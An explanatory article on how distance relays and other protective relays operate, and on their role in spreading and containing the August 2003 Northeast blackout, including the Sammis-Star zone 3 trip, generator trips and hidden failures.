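# When protective relays work exactly as set and the grid still fails: relay settings as misspecified objectives

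## How a protective relay decides, and two meanings of "correct"

A protective relay is a device that measures current, voltage or frequency at one place in an electric grid and signals a circuit breaker to open when the measurement meets a preset condition. The breaker then disconnects a line, a generator or a group of customers. Engineers call the disconnection a trip and the preset condition a setting. A setting may be a threshold, a reach or a time delay. An engineer works it out from studies of the grid, and it stays the same until someone changes it.

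In several large blackouts, most of the relays operated as set and spread the failure by doing so. Each trip shifted power onto the remaining lines, and the extra stress caused further trips in a cascade. Engineers and accident researchers disagree about what went wrong. Some say the relays did their job, while others blame the settings or the structure of the whole system. A related problem arises in machine learning, where a trained controller can also satisfy its rule without achieving the rule's purpose. The disagreement about relays is hard to follow without knowing what makes a relay trip and what engineers mean by a correct trip.

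### Faults and breakers

A fault is a short circuit. Lightning, a tree, a broken insulator or a fallen wire opens a path from one conductor to another or to the ground. The current jumps, often to several times its normal value, and the voltage nearby collapses. The heat and magnetic force can quickly wreck equipment. Generators cannot send out their power while the voltage is down, but their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second.

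Designers can try to prevent failures or limit their effects. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a chapter of C. Russell Mason's textbook, describes trying to prevent them completely as futile or at least uneconomic. Relays and breakers limit the effects. Instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage to levels the relay can handle. If the relay's condition is met, the relay closes a circuit from the substation's battery to the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker opens its contacts and interrupts the current. *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice of two utilities in the American Midwest, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy. Their breakers at 345 kV (345,000 volts) generally take two cycles of the 60-hertz supply, about a thirtieth of a second, to interrupt a current, and those at other voltages typically take three.

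### The distance relay, step by step

A relay at the end of a line has to separate faults on its own line from faults elsewhere, and both from ordinary load. Current alone is a poor guide, because the current in a fault depends on which generators happen to be running. A distance relay uses a ratio instead. It measures the voltage V and the current I at its own end of the line and computes

Z = V / I

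The relay divides the voltage it measures by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. At a solid short circuit the voltage is close to zero, so nearly all the measured voltage drops along the wire between the relay and the fault. The apparent impedance is then roughly the impedance of that stretch of wire. Because this impedance is proportional to the wire's length, it indicates the distance to the fault.

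In an invented example, a 345 kV line with an impedance of 40 ohms runs from station A to station B, and a second 40-ohm line continues from B to C. The relay at A covers the direction toward B and compares the apparent impedance with three zones.

Zone 1 reaches 32 ohms, or 80 percent of the first line, and trips without deliberate delay. It stops short of station B because measuring errors might otherwise make the relay trip for a fault just past the station.

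Zone 2 reaches 50 ohms, which covers the last fifth of the line and the beginning of the next one. According to Mason's textbook, hosted by GE Vernova, zone 2 customarily covers at least 20 percent of the adjoining line, with its reach limited so that it does not compete with the second zones of relays further on. At the two Midwestern utilities, zone 2 typically trips within 14 to 30 cycles, or roughly a quarter to half a second.

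Zone 3 reaches 100 ohms, past station C, and waits longest, commonly a second or more.

If a fault occurs halfway between A and B, the apparent impedance at A drops to 20 ohms and the relay there trips at once. If the fault is halfway between B and C, 60 ohms from A, the relay at A starts its zone 3 timer. The fault is also in zone 1 of the relay at B, which should clear it within a few cycles. The current then falls, the apparent impedance at A rises out of zone 3, and the timer resets. The relay at A trips only if the impedance stays in zone 3 for the whole delay.

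### Why the backup zones reach so far

The relay at A backs up the second line's own relays because relays, breakers and batteries can fail. A battery failure can disable the protection of an entire substation, and then only equipment elsewhere can clear the fault. Mulawarman and colleagues report that, of their two utilities, Xcel plans for both a stuck breaker and the complete loss of a battery, while Great River Energy treats battery loss as rare and accepts the risk.

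A substation with a stuck breaker can also send a trip signal to the far ends of its lines. This is faster than relying on a long-reaching zone, but it needs communications channels that used to cost too much for general use. A long-reaching zone needs no channel. The same paper calls it a cost-effective answer to failures at the neighbouring substation, and says that for dependable backup it must cover every fault on every circuit that leaves that substation.

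This requirement lengthens the reach, often by more than one would expect from the length of the lines. When other lines also feed current into a fault beyond B, they raise the voltage at A without adding to the current that the relay at A measures. The ratio of voltage to current is then too high, and the fault appears further away than it is. Engineers compensate by setting a longer reach, which also covers more of the impedances that heavy load can produce.

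### How a healthy line becomes a "fault"

Load also has an apparent impedance. On a lightly loaded line, the current is small, so the apparent impedance is far larger than the reach of any zone. As the load grows, it falls toward the zones.

Load and faults differ in the angle of the apparent impedance as well as its size. This angle is how far the alternating current lags behind the voltage. A fault on a high-voltage line gives an angle close to the line's own impedance angle, around 85 degrees. Load gives a smaller angle, φ, because most of its power does useful work. The rest is reactive power, which flows back and forth and sustains magnetic and electric fields. The more reactive power a line carries relative to useful power, the larger φ becomes.

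Many distance relays therefore use a mho characteristic, a zone that forms a circle on a diagram of resistance against reactance. The circle passes through the point representing the relay's location, and its diameter is the reach. In the example it extends 100 ohms at an angle of 85 degrees and less at any other angle. The circle's width is useful because the arc in a real fault adds resistance, which moves the fault sideways on the diagram, toward the loads. NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays* (2005) gives an example in which an arc between conductors 22 feet apart adds about 2 ohms if the relay clears it quickly, and more than 10 ohms after one second in a 30 mph wind. (NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid.)

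The load that trips zone 3 follows from the geometry. A chord drawn from one end of a circle's diameter, at some angle to that diameter, has a length equal to the diameter times the cosine of the angle. In the direction of the load angle, zone 3 thus extends 100 × cos(85° − φ) ohms. A load of S megavolt-amperes (MVA, the measure of useful and reactive power combined) at V kilovolts has an apparent impedance of V²/S ohms. The relay's timer starts when the two are equal:

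S = V² / (100 × cos(85° − φ))

For the invented line this gives the following limits.

| Voltage | Load angle φ | Edge of zone 3 | Load that trips it | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV (normal) | 30° | 57 ohms | about 2,075 MVA | about 3,470 amperes |
| 293 kV (85%) | 30° | 57 ohms | about 1,500 MVA | about 2,950 amperes |
| 293 kV (85%) | 45° | 77 ohms | about 1,120 MVA | about 2,210 amperes |

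The setting is the same in every row, yet the load that the line can carry without a trip drops by almost half. Lower voltage causes part of the drop, because the ratio for a given load falls with the square of the voltage. The larger angle causes the rest by moving the load toward the part of the circle where the relay reaches furthest.

In the table, a line carrying 1,200 MVA at normal voltage has an apparent impedance of 99 ohms, well outside the zone's edge at 57 ohms. When other lines go out of service and the voltage sags to 85 percent, the impedance drops to 72 ohms, still outside the zone. Then the area runs short of reactive power, more of it flows through this line, and φ rises to 45 degrees. The impedance is still 72 ohms, but the zone's edge at that angle is at 77 ohms, so the timer starts. The impedance stays inside the zone for a second and the breaker opens, although there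 was no short circuit at any point. In Ohio, the Sammis-Star line, also a 345 kV line, tripped on zone 3 without a fault on August 14, 2003, at 16:05:57 according to the timing in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

These conditions are realistic. NERC took its figures of 85 percent voltage and 30 degrees from the same day, when the grid was in an extreme state but not yet cascading, and it notes that some lines operate at 45 degrees. NERC's example line has a larger zone 3 reach than the invented one, 150 ohms at 85 degrees, to cover two 60-ohm lines with a 30-ohm margin. By the formula above, its relay would trip at about 1,970 amperes at 85 percent voltage and 30 degrees. The line's emergency rating, the current its conductors can carry for a long time in an emergency without overheating, is 2,000 amperes. Unless the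 engineer reshapes the circle, as the paper proposes, the relay would disconnect a line that is still within its rating.

The time scales differ even more than the currents. Conductors heat up slowly, and the same paper treats 150 percent of the emergency rating as representative of the limits that some operators already allowed for 15 minutes. The relay acts after about a second. It measures only the voltage and current at one place, so it cannot distinguish a long-lasting overload from a distant short circuit that no other device has cleared if both put the apparent impedance at the same point in the circle.

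### Dependability and security

Engineers want a relay to have both dependability, which means it trips whenever a trip is needed, and security, which means it does not trip otherwise. Almost every design choice trades some of one for the other. If either of two relays can open the breaker on its own, a fault goes uncleared only when both fail, but a false signal from either causes a needless trip. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Xcel requires such agreement for trip signals it sends over the power lines themselves, where noise can imitate a signal, so the relay may trip only when both of two receivers report one.

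Setting a relay's reach involves the same kind of choice. A longer zone 3 detects more distant faults, but it is also more likely to trip on heavy load. NERC's standard *Transmission Relay Loadability* requires settings that do not limit how much power the lines can carry and that still protect reliably against all faults. Mulawarman and colleagues warn that in some parts of a grid there may be no reach that meets both requirements at an acceptable clearing speed.

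Designers have traditionally favoured dependability because an uncleared fault destroys equipment, endangers people and may throw generators out of step. A needless trip usually does little harm, since planners build the grid to survive the loss of any single line and operators can put the line back into service. Over an ordinary year this looks like an excellent trade-off, but it depends on needless trips happening one at a time and on neighbouring lines having spare capacity. Neither may be true when voltages are low and flows are heavy, and the engineer chose the relay's reach long before those conditions arose.

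The preference also shows in how relays misoperate. In *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (2021), Christopher Sticht of Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported misoperations.

### Operating as set and operating as intended

"Misoperation" has an official definition, which partly settles what people mean by a correct trip. NERC's standard *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, whose current version took effect in April 2021, defines it as any case in which a composite protection system does not work "as intended for protection purposes." ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC, still quotes this wording in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment*. A composite protection system is all the equipment that jointly protects one line, transformer or generator, excluding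 backup from a neighbour's relays.

The definition divides misoperations into six categories. A system can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip unnecessarily, and each of these can happen during a fault or without one. A trip counts as too slow only if the delay caused another element's protection to operate. The relevant category for the relay at A is the sixth, an unnecessary trip for a condition other than a fault. This category exempts only trips that personnel cause during work on site.

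The examples in the standard show that a relay can follow its settings exactly and still misoperate. In one, a short circuit occurs at a generator's terminals, and the generator's protection waits as set, but its time delay is inappropriate. Meanwhile the backup zone of a nearby transmission line, which is correctly set, reaches its own time limit and trips the line. Under the standard, this is one misoperation, attributed to the generator's protection. In another example, an error in a relay's settings trips a capacitor bank when its owner switches it on, which is also a misoperation. By contrast, a zone that reaches beyond its own line and trips because a relay elsewhere failed has operated properly.

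"Correct" has two meanings for a relay. A relay operates as set when it does what its settings prescribe for the values it measures, and it operates as intended when it does what its designers wanted in that situation. In the zone 3 trip at 1,200 MVA, the relay operated as set, because the apparent impedance stayed inside the circle for the full delay. A technician who tested the relay the next morning would find nothing to repair. But the relay did not operate as intended, because the purpose of zone 3 is to clear faults that other relays have missed, and there was no fault. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024) states more generally that line protection is meant to protect the system against faults and should not trip early on a short overload that operators could still relieve.

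The official definition does not fully settle the question here, because the standard leaves the judgement to the owner of the equipment, who has to ask whether the speed and outcome of an operation met the owner's objective. Several of its examples depend on what the owner intended. A line that trips on a stable power swing (a temporary surge of power back and forth between groups of generators) counts as a misoperation if the owner had switched on a function to block such trips and the function did not work. The example does not cover an owner who had never switched it on. None of the examples concerns a plain overload. An owner who had knowingly accepted that zone 3 would trip above a certain load could argue that the relay did what the owner intended. But the plain wording of the sixth category counts against that argument, and Sticht writes, with what seems like appropriate caution,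 that the zone 3 trips of August 2003 "represent what would often be called relay misoperations."

Misoperation statistics do not remove the difficulty. ReliabilityFirst's "incorrect settings" cause category covers errors in the settings that engineers issue, including those caused by inaccurate models of the grid. The category fits a relay whose engineer meant to enter 100 ohms and entered 150, but it fits less well when the engineer properly calculated 100 from the utility's own criteria and those criteria did not account for the load.

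### Hidden failures

A third kind of case, the hidden failure, is easy to confuse with the overload trip. A hidden failure is a defect, such as a failed component, an inappropriate setting or a wrong connection, that nobody detects until another event in the grid exposes it and the defect starts a cascade. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a report that Virginia Polytechnic Institute wrote for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, established the concept and paired it with a "region of vulnerability", the part of the grid in which a disturbance will activate the defect.

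NERC's standard on misoperations gives an example, though it does not use the term. Some lines rely on a blocking signal. When a fault lies outside the line, equipment at one end sends a signal that keeps the relay at the other end from tripping. In the example, someone leaves the switch for this signal off. This has no effect until a fault occurs on another line in the area. That line's own relays clear the fault properly, but the blocking signal never arrives, so the healthy line trips too.

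Here the equipment was not in the state its designers had specified, and a careful inspection would have found the switch. An inspection of the relay at A would find the reach at 100 ohms, as on the settings sheet. The definition of a hidden failure does include an "inappropriate setting", so someone who considers 100 ohms inappropriate could call the overload trip a hidden failure too. But they would have to judge what the setting ought to achieve, which they can't do just by comparing the relay with its paperwork.

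## The August 2003 blackout: what the relays did

On August 14, 2003, relays that would have passed such an inspection opened many of the key transmission lines in Ohio and Michigan. Within about seven minutes, an estimated 50 million people in eight U.S. states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, set up the next day, reconstructed the sequence. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also contains much of the engineering behind the task force's findings, and the two accounts mostly agree.

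### The afternoon in Ohio

The failures began on the network of FirstEnergy, which served Cleveland and Akron. Its control-room alarm software stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not suspect this for more than 90 minutes. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its 345 kV lines touched trees that the company had let grow too close, and relays tripped each line for a real short circuit. The power shifted onto other lines, including the weaker 138 kV network around Akron, which began to fail at 15:39. The operators did not know how bad conditions were and disconnected no customers to relieve the lines. The area also had no automatic undervoltage load shedding, which cuts off blocks of customers when the voltage falls too low. According to the task force, shedding 1,500 megawatts (MW) of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped might have prevented the blackout.

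### Sammis-Star

At 16:05:55 a badly overloaded 138 kV line, Dale-West Canton, opened, and its power moved back onto the remaining 345 kV lines. Sammis-Star was now above 120 percent of its rating (NERC elsewhere gives 130 percent of the emergency rating). The zone 3 relay at the Sammis end tripped Sammis-Star two seconds later, an interval that fits a zone 3 timer.

Heavy load and depressed voltage had brought the apparent impedance into the relay's circle, although the system had no fault or major power swing at that moment. Reactive power flow on the line, which was almost ten times its level earlier in the day, contributed.

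Engineers gave the relay a long reach so that it would detect a fault on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation if a breaker there failed. The transformer adds considerable impedance, so the relay's circle had to be large to cover it.

The load exceeded the rating of substation equipment, not the conductors, so the line was not about to sag into a tree. FirstEnergy assumed that the line's emergency rating was 1,310 MVA, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA, and the relay's setting contained neither number.

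Breakers often reclose automatically after an ordinary fault, because most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Engineers do not let backup trips start a reclosure, so the Sammis-Star line stayed open. This cut the last 345 kV path from the southeast into northern Ohio.

### Thirteen more lines

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another thirteen important 345 kV and 138 kV lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to do the same job. The task force names six of them, listed here after Sammis-Star with the loadings it simulated.

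| Time | Line | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Overload and low voltage, no fault |
| 16:08:59 | Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum | Overloaded; ground faults as well as a zone 3 trip |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central | Overloaded; voltage at 80 percent |
| 16:10:36.2 | Argenta-Battle Creek | Western Michigan interface not overloaded |
| 16:10:36.3 | Argenta-Tompkins | Western Michigan interface not overloaded |
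| 16:10:36.8 | Battle Creek-Oneida | Tripped half a second after the Argenta lines |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry-Ashtabula | Loaded to about 130 percent |

The trips had different causes. The Muskingum line first opened on a real ground fault, reclosed, opened again at another station, reclosed, tripped on zone 3, and finally locked open on another ground fault. Although zone 3 played a part, the line is a poor example of a relay tripping on load as if it were a short circuit.

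For about three minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, other lines in Ohio kept overloading and tripping, but power flows settled after each loss. Then the East Lima-Fostoria Central line tripped, cutting the main route for power from the south and west into Cleveland and Toledo. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW, and power began to swing back and forth as far away as New York.

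About 90 seconds later the failures reached Michigan. On the 345 kV lines into the Argenta substation, engineers had set the zone 2 relays to protect against a breaker failure at a distant station. The relays overreached their own lines by more than 200 percent and lacked the usual intentional delay, so a momentary drop in apparent impedance was enough to trip them.

This probably explains an inconsistency in the record. The task force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays tripped after each line overloaded, but in its own simulation the lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north stayed below their normal ratings until they opened. The relays in Ohio did at least remove overloaded lines, but those at Argenta do not seem to have done so. After the blackout, Consumers Power, which maintained the lines, cut the Argenta relays' reach from 88 to 55 ohms. For a circular zone, at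 a given voltage and load angle, that raises the load needed to cause a trip by 60 percent.

Another automatic device at Argenta reclosed the Argenta-Battle Creek line less than a second after it opened, although the two sides of the breaker were by then 70 degrees apart in phase. Nothing at the station checked the angle first. Reconnecting a line in that state can damage generators, but the investigators found no sign that it did.

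Two more Michigan lines opened at 16:10:38.2 and 16:10:38.4, followed by Perry-Ashtabula, the last 345 kV link between northern Ohio and the east. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland now drew power through the one large path left, which ran around Lake Erie from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan peaked at 3,700 MW and then reversed within about a second.

Zone 3 mattered less from this point on. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped on zone 1. On lines that long, a power swing can enter even the zone 1 circle, and zone 1 has no timer to let the swing pass. By 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, which kept the blackout from spreading much further south and west.

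### What the investigators concluded about the relays

The task force wrote that all of these zone 2 and zone 3 relays "operated according to their settings," and it concluded the same about the transmission line relays in general. It noted that such relays cannot distinguish a cascade from a fault, so they keep opening healthy lines and widen the blackout.

The task force called these relays the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the geographic spread. Engineers use the term when components that should fail independently fail together for the same reason. None of these relays malfunctioned, but they shared a design rule, and low voltage and heavy flow triggered it on one line after another. Because the trips came so quickly, the task force concluded that neither operators nor the automatic equipment then in place could have contained the cascade after 16:05:57.

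Even so, it wrote that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. How much this distinction matters depends on what the investigators meant by a cause. NERC counted a condition as a cause only if the chain of events might have broken without it, and the causes together had to be enough to produce the blackout. NERC also looked for causes only before the Sammis-Star trip, because it judged that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop afterwards with the protection then installed. Its list of causes contains the failed alarms, the trees and the poor support from regional coordinators, while relay protection appears on a separate list of "other deficiencies".

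That cut-off excludes the thirteen later trips almost by definition. The relay on Sammis-Star is a harder case because it opened the line whose loss set off the wider cascade. NERC reasonably treats that trip as a consequence of the tree contacts, though one could say the same of many intermediate steps in an accident.

NERC's recommendations name undervoltage load shedding and better application of zone 3 relays as the two measures that would have been "crucial in slowing or stopping" the cascade. NERC found that many of the zone 3 relays that tripped lacked an adequate margin above the lines' emergency ratings, and it held that lines should not trip at all for such short overloads.

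It is less clear whether the relays operated as intended. The task force describes zone 3 as a backup that should not trip under typical emergency conditions, and conditions on August 14 were well beyond typical. It also notes that a few lines, because of their length and layout, need such a long reach that the zone 3 setting comes close to the line's long-term emergency limit. Engineers knew about this risk before 2003, and many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above, though others had kept it. NERC adds that the Northeast's settings for lines, generators and load shedding may not have been sufficient to make a cascade less likely or less severe, "nor were they intended to do so."

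### The generators

At least 265 power plants, with more than 508 generating units, shut down. The task force divided the unit trips into three intervals.

| Interval | Units | Share | State of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 to 16:10:38.6 | 29 | 6% | Lines tripping in Ohio and Michigan |
| 16:10:38.6 to 16:10:45.2 | 50 | 10% | Regions falling out of step and separating |
| After 16:10:45.2 | 431 | 84% | The separated Northeast breaking up |

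The recorded times are only a rough guide to what caused each trip, because many generator relays act after a delay of milliseconds or seconds. The controls of one large unit worked to counter the disturbance from 16:10:37 until 16:11:47.

Most generating units had nothing wrong with them and tripped because of conditions on the grid. This was often plainly the right outcome, because a generator speeds up when it loses all its customers and slows down when it suddenly has to feed a whole city, and either can wreck a turbine. But the task force judged that some units tripped in conditions that did not justify it.

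Undervoltage relays are the best-documented example. Some were set to trip a generator when the voltage fell to 90 percent of normal, or even sooner, which would remove its reactive power just when the grid most needed it. The task force was not sure why generators needed this protection, since low voltage alone does not necessarily harm them. It can harm the motors that run a plant's pumps and fans, but those stall at about 70 percent, and their starters drop out at about 75 percent, so the task force reasoned that any undervoltage trip should be set at 80 percent or lower.

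In *Coordinating Generator Protection with Transmission Protection and Generator Control*, Mozina, an engineer at the relay maker Beckwith Electric, describes running generators that were tripped by a scheme meant for idle ones. The scheme protects large generators if someone accidentally connects them to the grid while they are shut down. An undervoltage relay arms a fast overcurrent relay, on the assumption that low voltage means the generator is off-line. On August 14, voltage sagged at generators that were running, and the scheme armed and tripped seven of them. Mozina reports that their undervoltage settings were believed to be above the recommended level, which is less than 50 percent of normal voltage, and this would make these hidden failures.

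New Brunswick had an automatic scheme to disconnect certain generators if it lost its 345 kV link to New England. The power surge triggered the scheme, which disconnected 380 MW of generation even though the link stayed in service throughout.

### Load shedding and generator protection

Once the Northeast had broken away and begun to split into islands, each island had to balance its own generation and load. If an island has too little generation, its generators slow down and its frequency drops below the normal 60 hertz (Hz). Underfrequency load shedding is meant to stop the fall by disconnecting blocks of customers. In New York and most of the Northeast, it began at 59.3 Hz and disconnected more blocks as the frequency sank. The last block was supposed to be disconnected just above 57.5 Hz, the point at which generators' own relays disconnect them to protect the turbines.

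Load shedding only works if customers are disconnected before generators trip. A hypothetical island with 10,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation can restore the balance by shedding 2,000 MW. If 1,000 MW of generation trips in the meantime, the island is 1,000 MW short again and must shed more. NERC required schemes that could shed at least 25 to 30 percent of the load, so an island that keeps losing generators can run out of blocks of load to shed. Frequency also keeps falling for several cycles after a large block is disconnected, so a generator relay with too short a delay can trip during that time even though enough load has already been shed.

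The task force found that many generators' settings were not coordinated with the region's load shedding, which made the shedding less effective. It wrote that this poor coordination, together with the unjustified trips, "precipitated the blackouts in Ontario and New York." It wanted frequency-related trips to happen only after load shedding. It also doubted that some of the overexcitation relays, which respond to the ratio of voltage to frequency, matched the controls of the machines they protected. Seventeen units reportedly tripped because of overexcitation.

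New York shed 10,648 MW of load and Ontario shed 7,800 MW. Ontario's frequency still fell to 56 Hz, and the province lost 22,500 MW of load, including Toronto and Ottawa. Around Niagara, generation briefly exceeded load because large Ontario hydroelectric stations had ended up connected to western New York while it was shedding load. The frequency there rose to 63.4 Hz, and the high frequency tripped five American nuclear units in the area.

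It is hard to tell how much difference better coordination would have made. Voltage and frequency were swinging so violently that the task force thought even a perfect balance of load and generation might not have stabilized the islands, and that the island containing New York City would probably have collapsed anyway. The task force also attributed much of the blackout's extent to the "high number" of generators that tripped before the islands formed, but it counted only 79 such units, or about 16 percent. These could still have mattered a great deal if they were large or in the wrong places.

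### Which trips were correct

The task force found that the relays on the transmission lines operated as set, including those on Sammis-Star and the thirteen lines that followed. It made no such finding for the generators as a group, though it could confirm that some tripped as designed, such as the Perry nuclear plant near Cleveland, which tripped on low frequency. The undervoltage relays with thresholds of 90 percent or more presumably operated as set too, though their trips looked unjustified.

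Investigators got no useful information about the cause from 40 percent of the generating units that tripped during or after the cascade, roughly 200 units, and the task force did not expect ever to explain those trips fully. The record that Mozina uses covers fewer units, 290, and lists 96 of their trips as unknown. Even for the trips with a known cause, he writes, no information directly shows which were appropriate for conditions on the grid and which were nuisance trips. Mozina calls undervoltage the largest identifiable cause, but the task force attributes 6 percent of the reporting generators' trips to undervoltage and 10 percent to underfrequency.

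## The view that the relays did their job

The line relays operated as set on August 14, so one could conclude that nothing was wrong with them. A relay exists to protect equipment and people. On this view, the relays did that, and the blackout resulted from what people had let happen to the grid before the first zone 3 timer started.

### What a trip saves

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that too much current can melt aluminium conductors and that a generator running too far from its normal frequency can lose turbine blades. Generators are usually the most expensive units on a grid, so engineers set them to disconnect when conditions become unacceptable. A generator that disconnects undamaged can help rebuild the grid afterwards.

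A wrecked machine has to be replaced, and replacements are slow to arrive. MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, reports that the wait for a large substation transformer was one to two years before 2020 and more than five years in 2024. Power Magazine put it at over two years for large units in 2026. The 2003 blackout lasted up to four days in parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. If the surges had destroyed a few dozen large transformers and generators, the same areas might have been short of power for a year or more.

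Ian Dobson, an engineer who studies cascading failures, told Iowa State University that equipment can disconnect to protect itself, "but if you disconnect enough things, you get a blackout." Someone who thinks the relays did their job can accept this and still prefer a blackout to damaged power plants.

### Running the grid outside its limits

Engineers choose relay settings for a grid that can lose any one major element and keep running. According to Tziouvaras's *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances* (2006), blackouts typically come when a heavily loaded grid is running outside its design limits and loses several elements in quick succession. Tziouvaras, who worked for the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, says relays usually keep a disturbance from spreading. His list of the main causes of recent blackouts starts with poor tree trimming and operators who did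 not understand the state of their system.

NERC took a similar view. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists the factors that blackout shared with those of 1965 and July 1996. The list includes "failure to operate within known safe limits" and does not mention relays. The first three 345 kV lines to fail in Ohio also fit this view. They were carrying 43.5, 87.5 and 93.2 percent of their ratings when they touched trees, according to Bialek's *Recent Blackouts in US and Continental Europe* (2004). Each line had a real short circuit, so no change to a relay's reach would have kept it in service.

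But a grid can go outside its operating limits without anyone having been careless. In southern Sweden on September 23, 2003, a valve problem shut down a nuclear unit at 12:30, removing 1,200 MW of generation. The grid coped as planned, and the operators had about 15 minutes to make it secure again. Five minutes later, a switching device in a substation broke and fell toward the neighbouring set of conductors, causing a short circuit across both sets. The relays correctly disconnected everything attached to either set, which removed four 400 kV lines and another 1,750 MW of generation. The resulting blackout affected about five million people in Sweden and Denmark, yet it is hard to identify anyone who failed to do their job.

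Bialek does not blame relays for the American blackout either. He blames the lack of coordinated monitoring and control between neighbouring grids. He also argues that mistakes and faults will always happen, and that a well-designed system should keep them local. If so, the limits are only part of the answer, since somebody also has to decide how the grid should behave outside them. Tziouvaras seems to accept this, because he also lists poor coordination of relays among the main causes.

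### How the grid split in 2003

The best evidence for this view is that relays stopped the cascade. At 16:10:39, as power swung back and forth around Lake Erie, the two long 345 kV lines from Homer City in Pennsylvania to New York opened on zone 1. The ties between New York and Ontario and between Ontario and Michigan are only about 2 miles long, so their zone 1 circles are small and a swing is less likely to enter them.

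Three 230 kV lines in the same corridor opened five seconds later. At 16:10:45 the last major path, a 500 kV line from New Jersey to New York, opened while carrying more than 3,000 MVA at 79 percent of normal voltage. This separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, which had about 3,700 MW more generation than it needed. Its frequency was 60.3 Hz, a small excess that it could absorb. No operator had caused any of this. The task force wrote that the relays had "performed exactly as they were designed to" and that the trips of the long Pennsylvania lines had not spread the cascade further.

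Other trips spared smaller areas. Two 104-mile lines along the north shore of Lake Superior opened on zone 1, which left the far northwest of Ontario connected to Manitoba and Minnesota and out of the blackout. Most of New England separated with the Maritime Provinces and stayed in operation, because it had been exporting close to 600 MW to New York and so had enough generation of its own. Western New York kept about half of its load, largely because of the hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence. Eastern New York had been importing power, and it collapsed even though the utility serving New York City shed more than 40 percent of its load.

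An island's survival depended heavily on how much generation it happened to contain when the lines opened. The grid split at the Homer City lines because they were long and the voltage was low, not because anyone had chosen to divide it there. The relays on those lines tripped on a surge as if it were a fault, which contained the cascade in Pennsylvania. The same weakness had spread the cascade in Ohio, where the Sammis-Star relay tripped on an overload.

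That does not show that a deliberate scheme would have done better. The task force considered whether special equipment could have separated a region from the grid before the surge arrived, and concluded that this would not have worked on August 14. Nothing that day could have triggered such a scheme in time, and the separation itself might have caused equally damaging swings.

### American Electric Power's account

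Eight days after the blackout, American Electric Power (2003), the utility to the south of FirstEnergy, defended its relays, which had opened lines to FirstEnergy near Canton and Findlay in Ohio. Henry Fayne, an executive vice president, said the automatic systems had "performed as designed" and kept the blackout off the company's network. He thought some lines had probably tripped "moments before they would have burned down." About 14,000 of the company's 5 million customers lost power.

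Some of those lines were certainly overloaded. The Canton Central-Cloverdale line was carrying 332 MVA, 169 percent of its summer emergency rating of 197 MVA. East Lima-Fostoria Central was carrying 2,000 MVA, 145 percent of its rating of 1,383 MVA. But the company gave no conductor temperatures, and 145 percent is just below the overload that some operators already allowed for 15 minutes. East Lima-Fostoria Central was back in service 1 minute and 44 seconds after it tripped, according to the company's own timeline. The task force notes that the Dale-West Canton line carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped.

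The East Lima-Fostoria Central trip kept a neighbour's disturbance out of American Electric Power's system, but it also cut a main supply route to Cleveland and Toledo. American Electric Power valued its entire transmission network at $3 billion, while estimates of the blackout's cost to the United States ran from $4 billion to $10 billion. The comparison is crude, since burned-out lines would also have prolonged the blackout, but it suggests that there is a limit to the losses worth accepting to save equipment.

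### The hidden-failure explanation

Another defense of the relays' purpose is that the danger comes from defective relays. Phadke and Thorp's *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996) calls hidden failures a common scenario in major disturbances. Phadke, in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, adds that such failures are rare but can be catastrophic when the grid is under stress. The remedy is to leave the relays' job unchanged, work out which lines and substations pose the greatest hazard, and supervise the relays there to catch the defective ones.

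They can use a region of vulnerability to decide where to look. In the invented example of a 40-ohm line from A to B followed by another from B to C, suppose the zone 3 timer at A has failed and no longer delays the trip. On most days this makes no difference. But zone 3 reaches 100 ohms, so a short circuit anywhere on the line from B to C, or up to 20 ohms past C, now trips the line from A to B at once. The relay at B clears the fault properly, but the grid still loses two lines instead of one. The region of vulnerability for this defect is the stretch from B to 20 ohms past C, along with whatever zone 3 covers on other lines out of B.

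Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, note that these regions rarely extend beyond adjacent lines and substations, which keeps the search manageable. An engineer can simulate a fault inside each region and check whether losing the extra line starts a cascade. Most of these simulations produce no cascade, so *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* used importance sampling, which makes rare events more likely in the simulation than in reality. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, lists 33 ways protection can fail like this.

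Phadke and colleagues proposed installing a second device where the hazard is greatest. It monitors the same signals as the relay, and its contacts are in series with the relay's, so the breaker opens only if both devices signal a trip.

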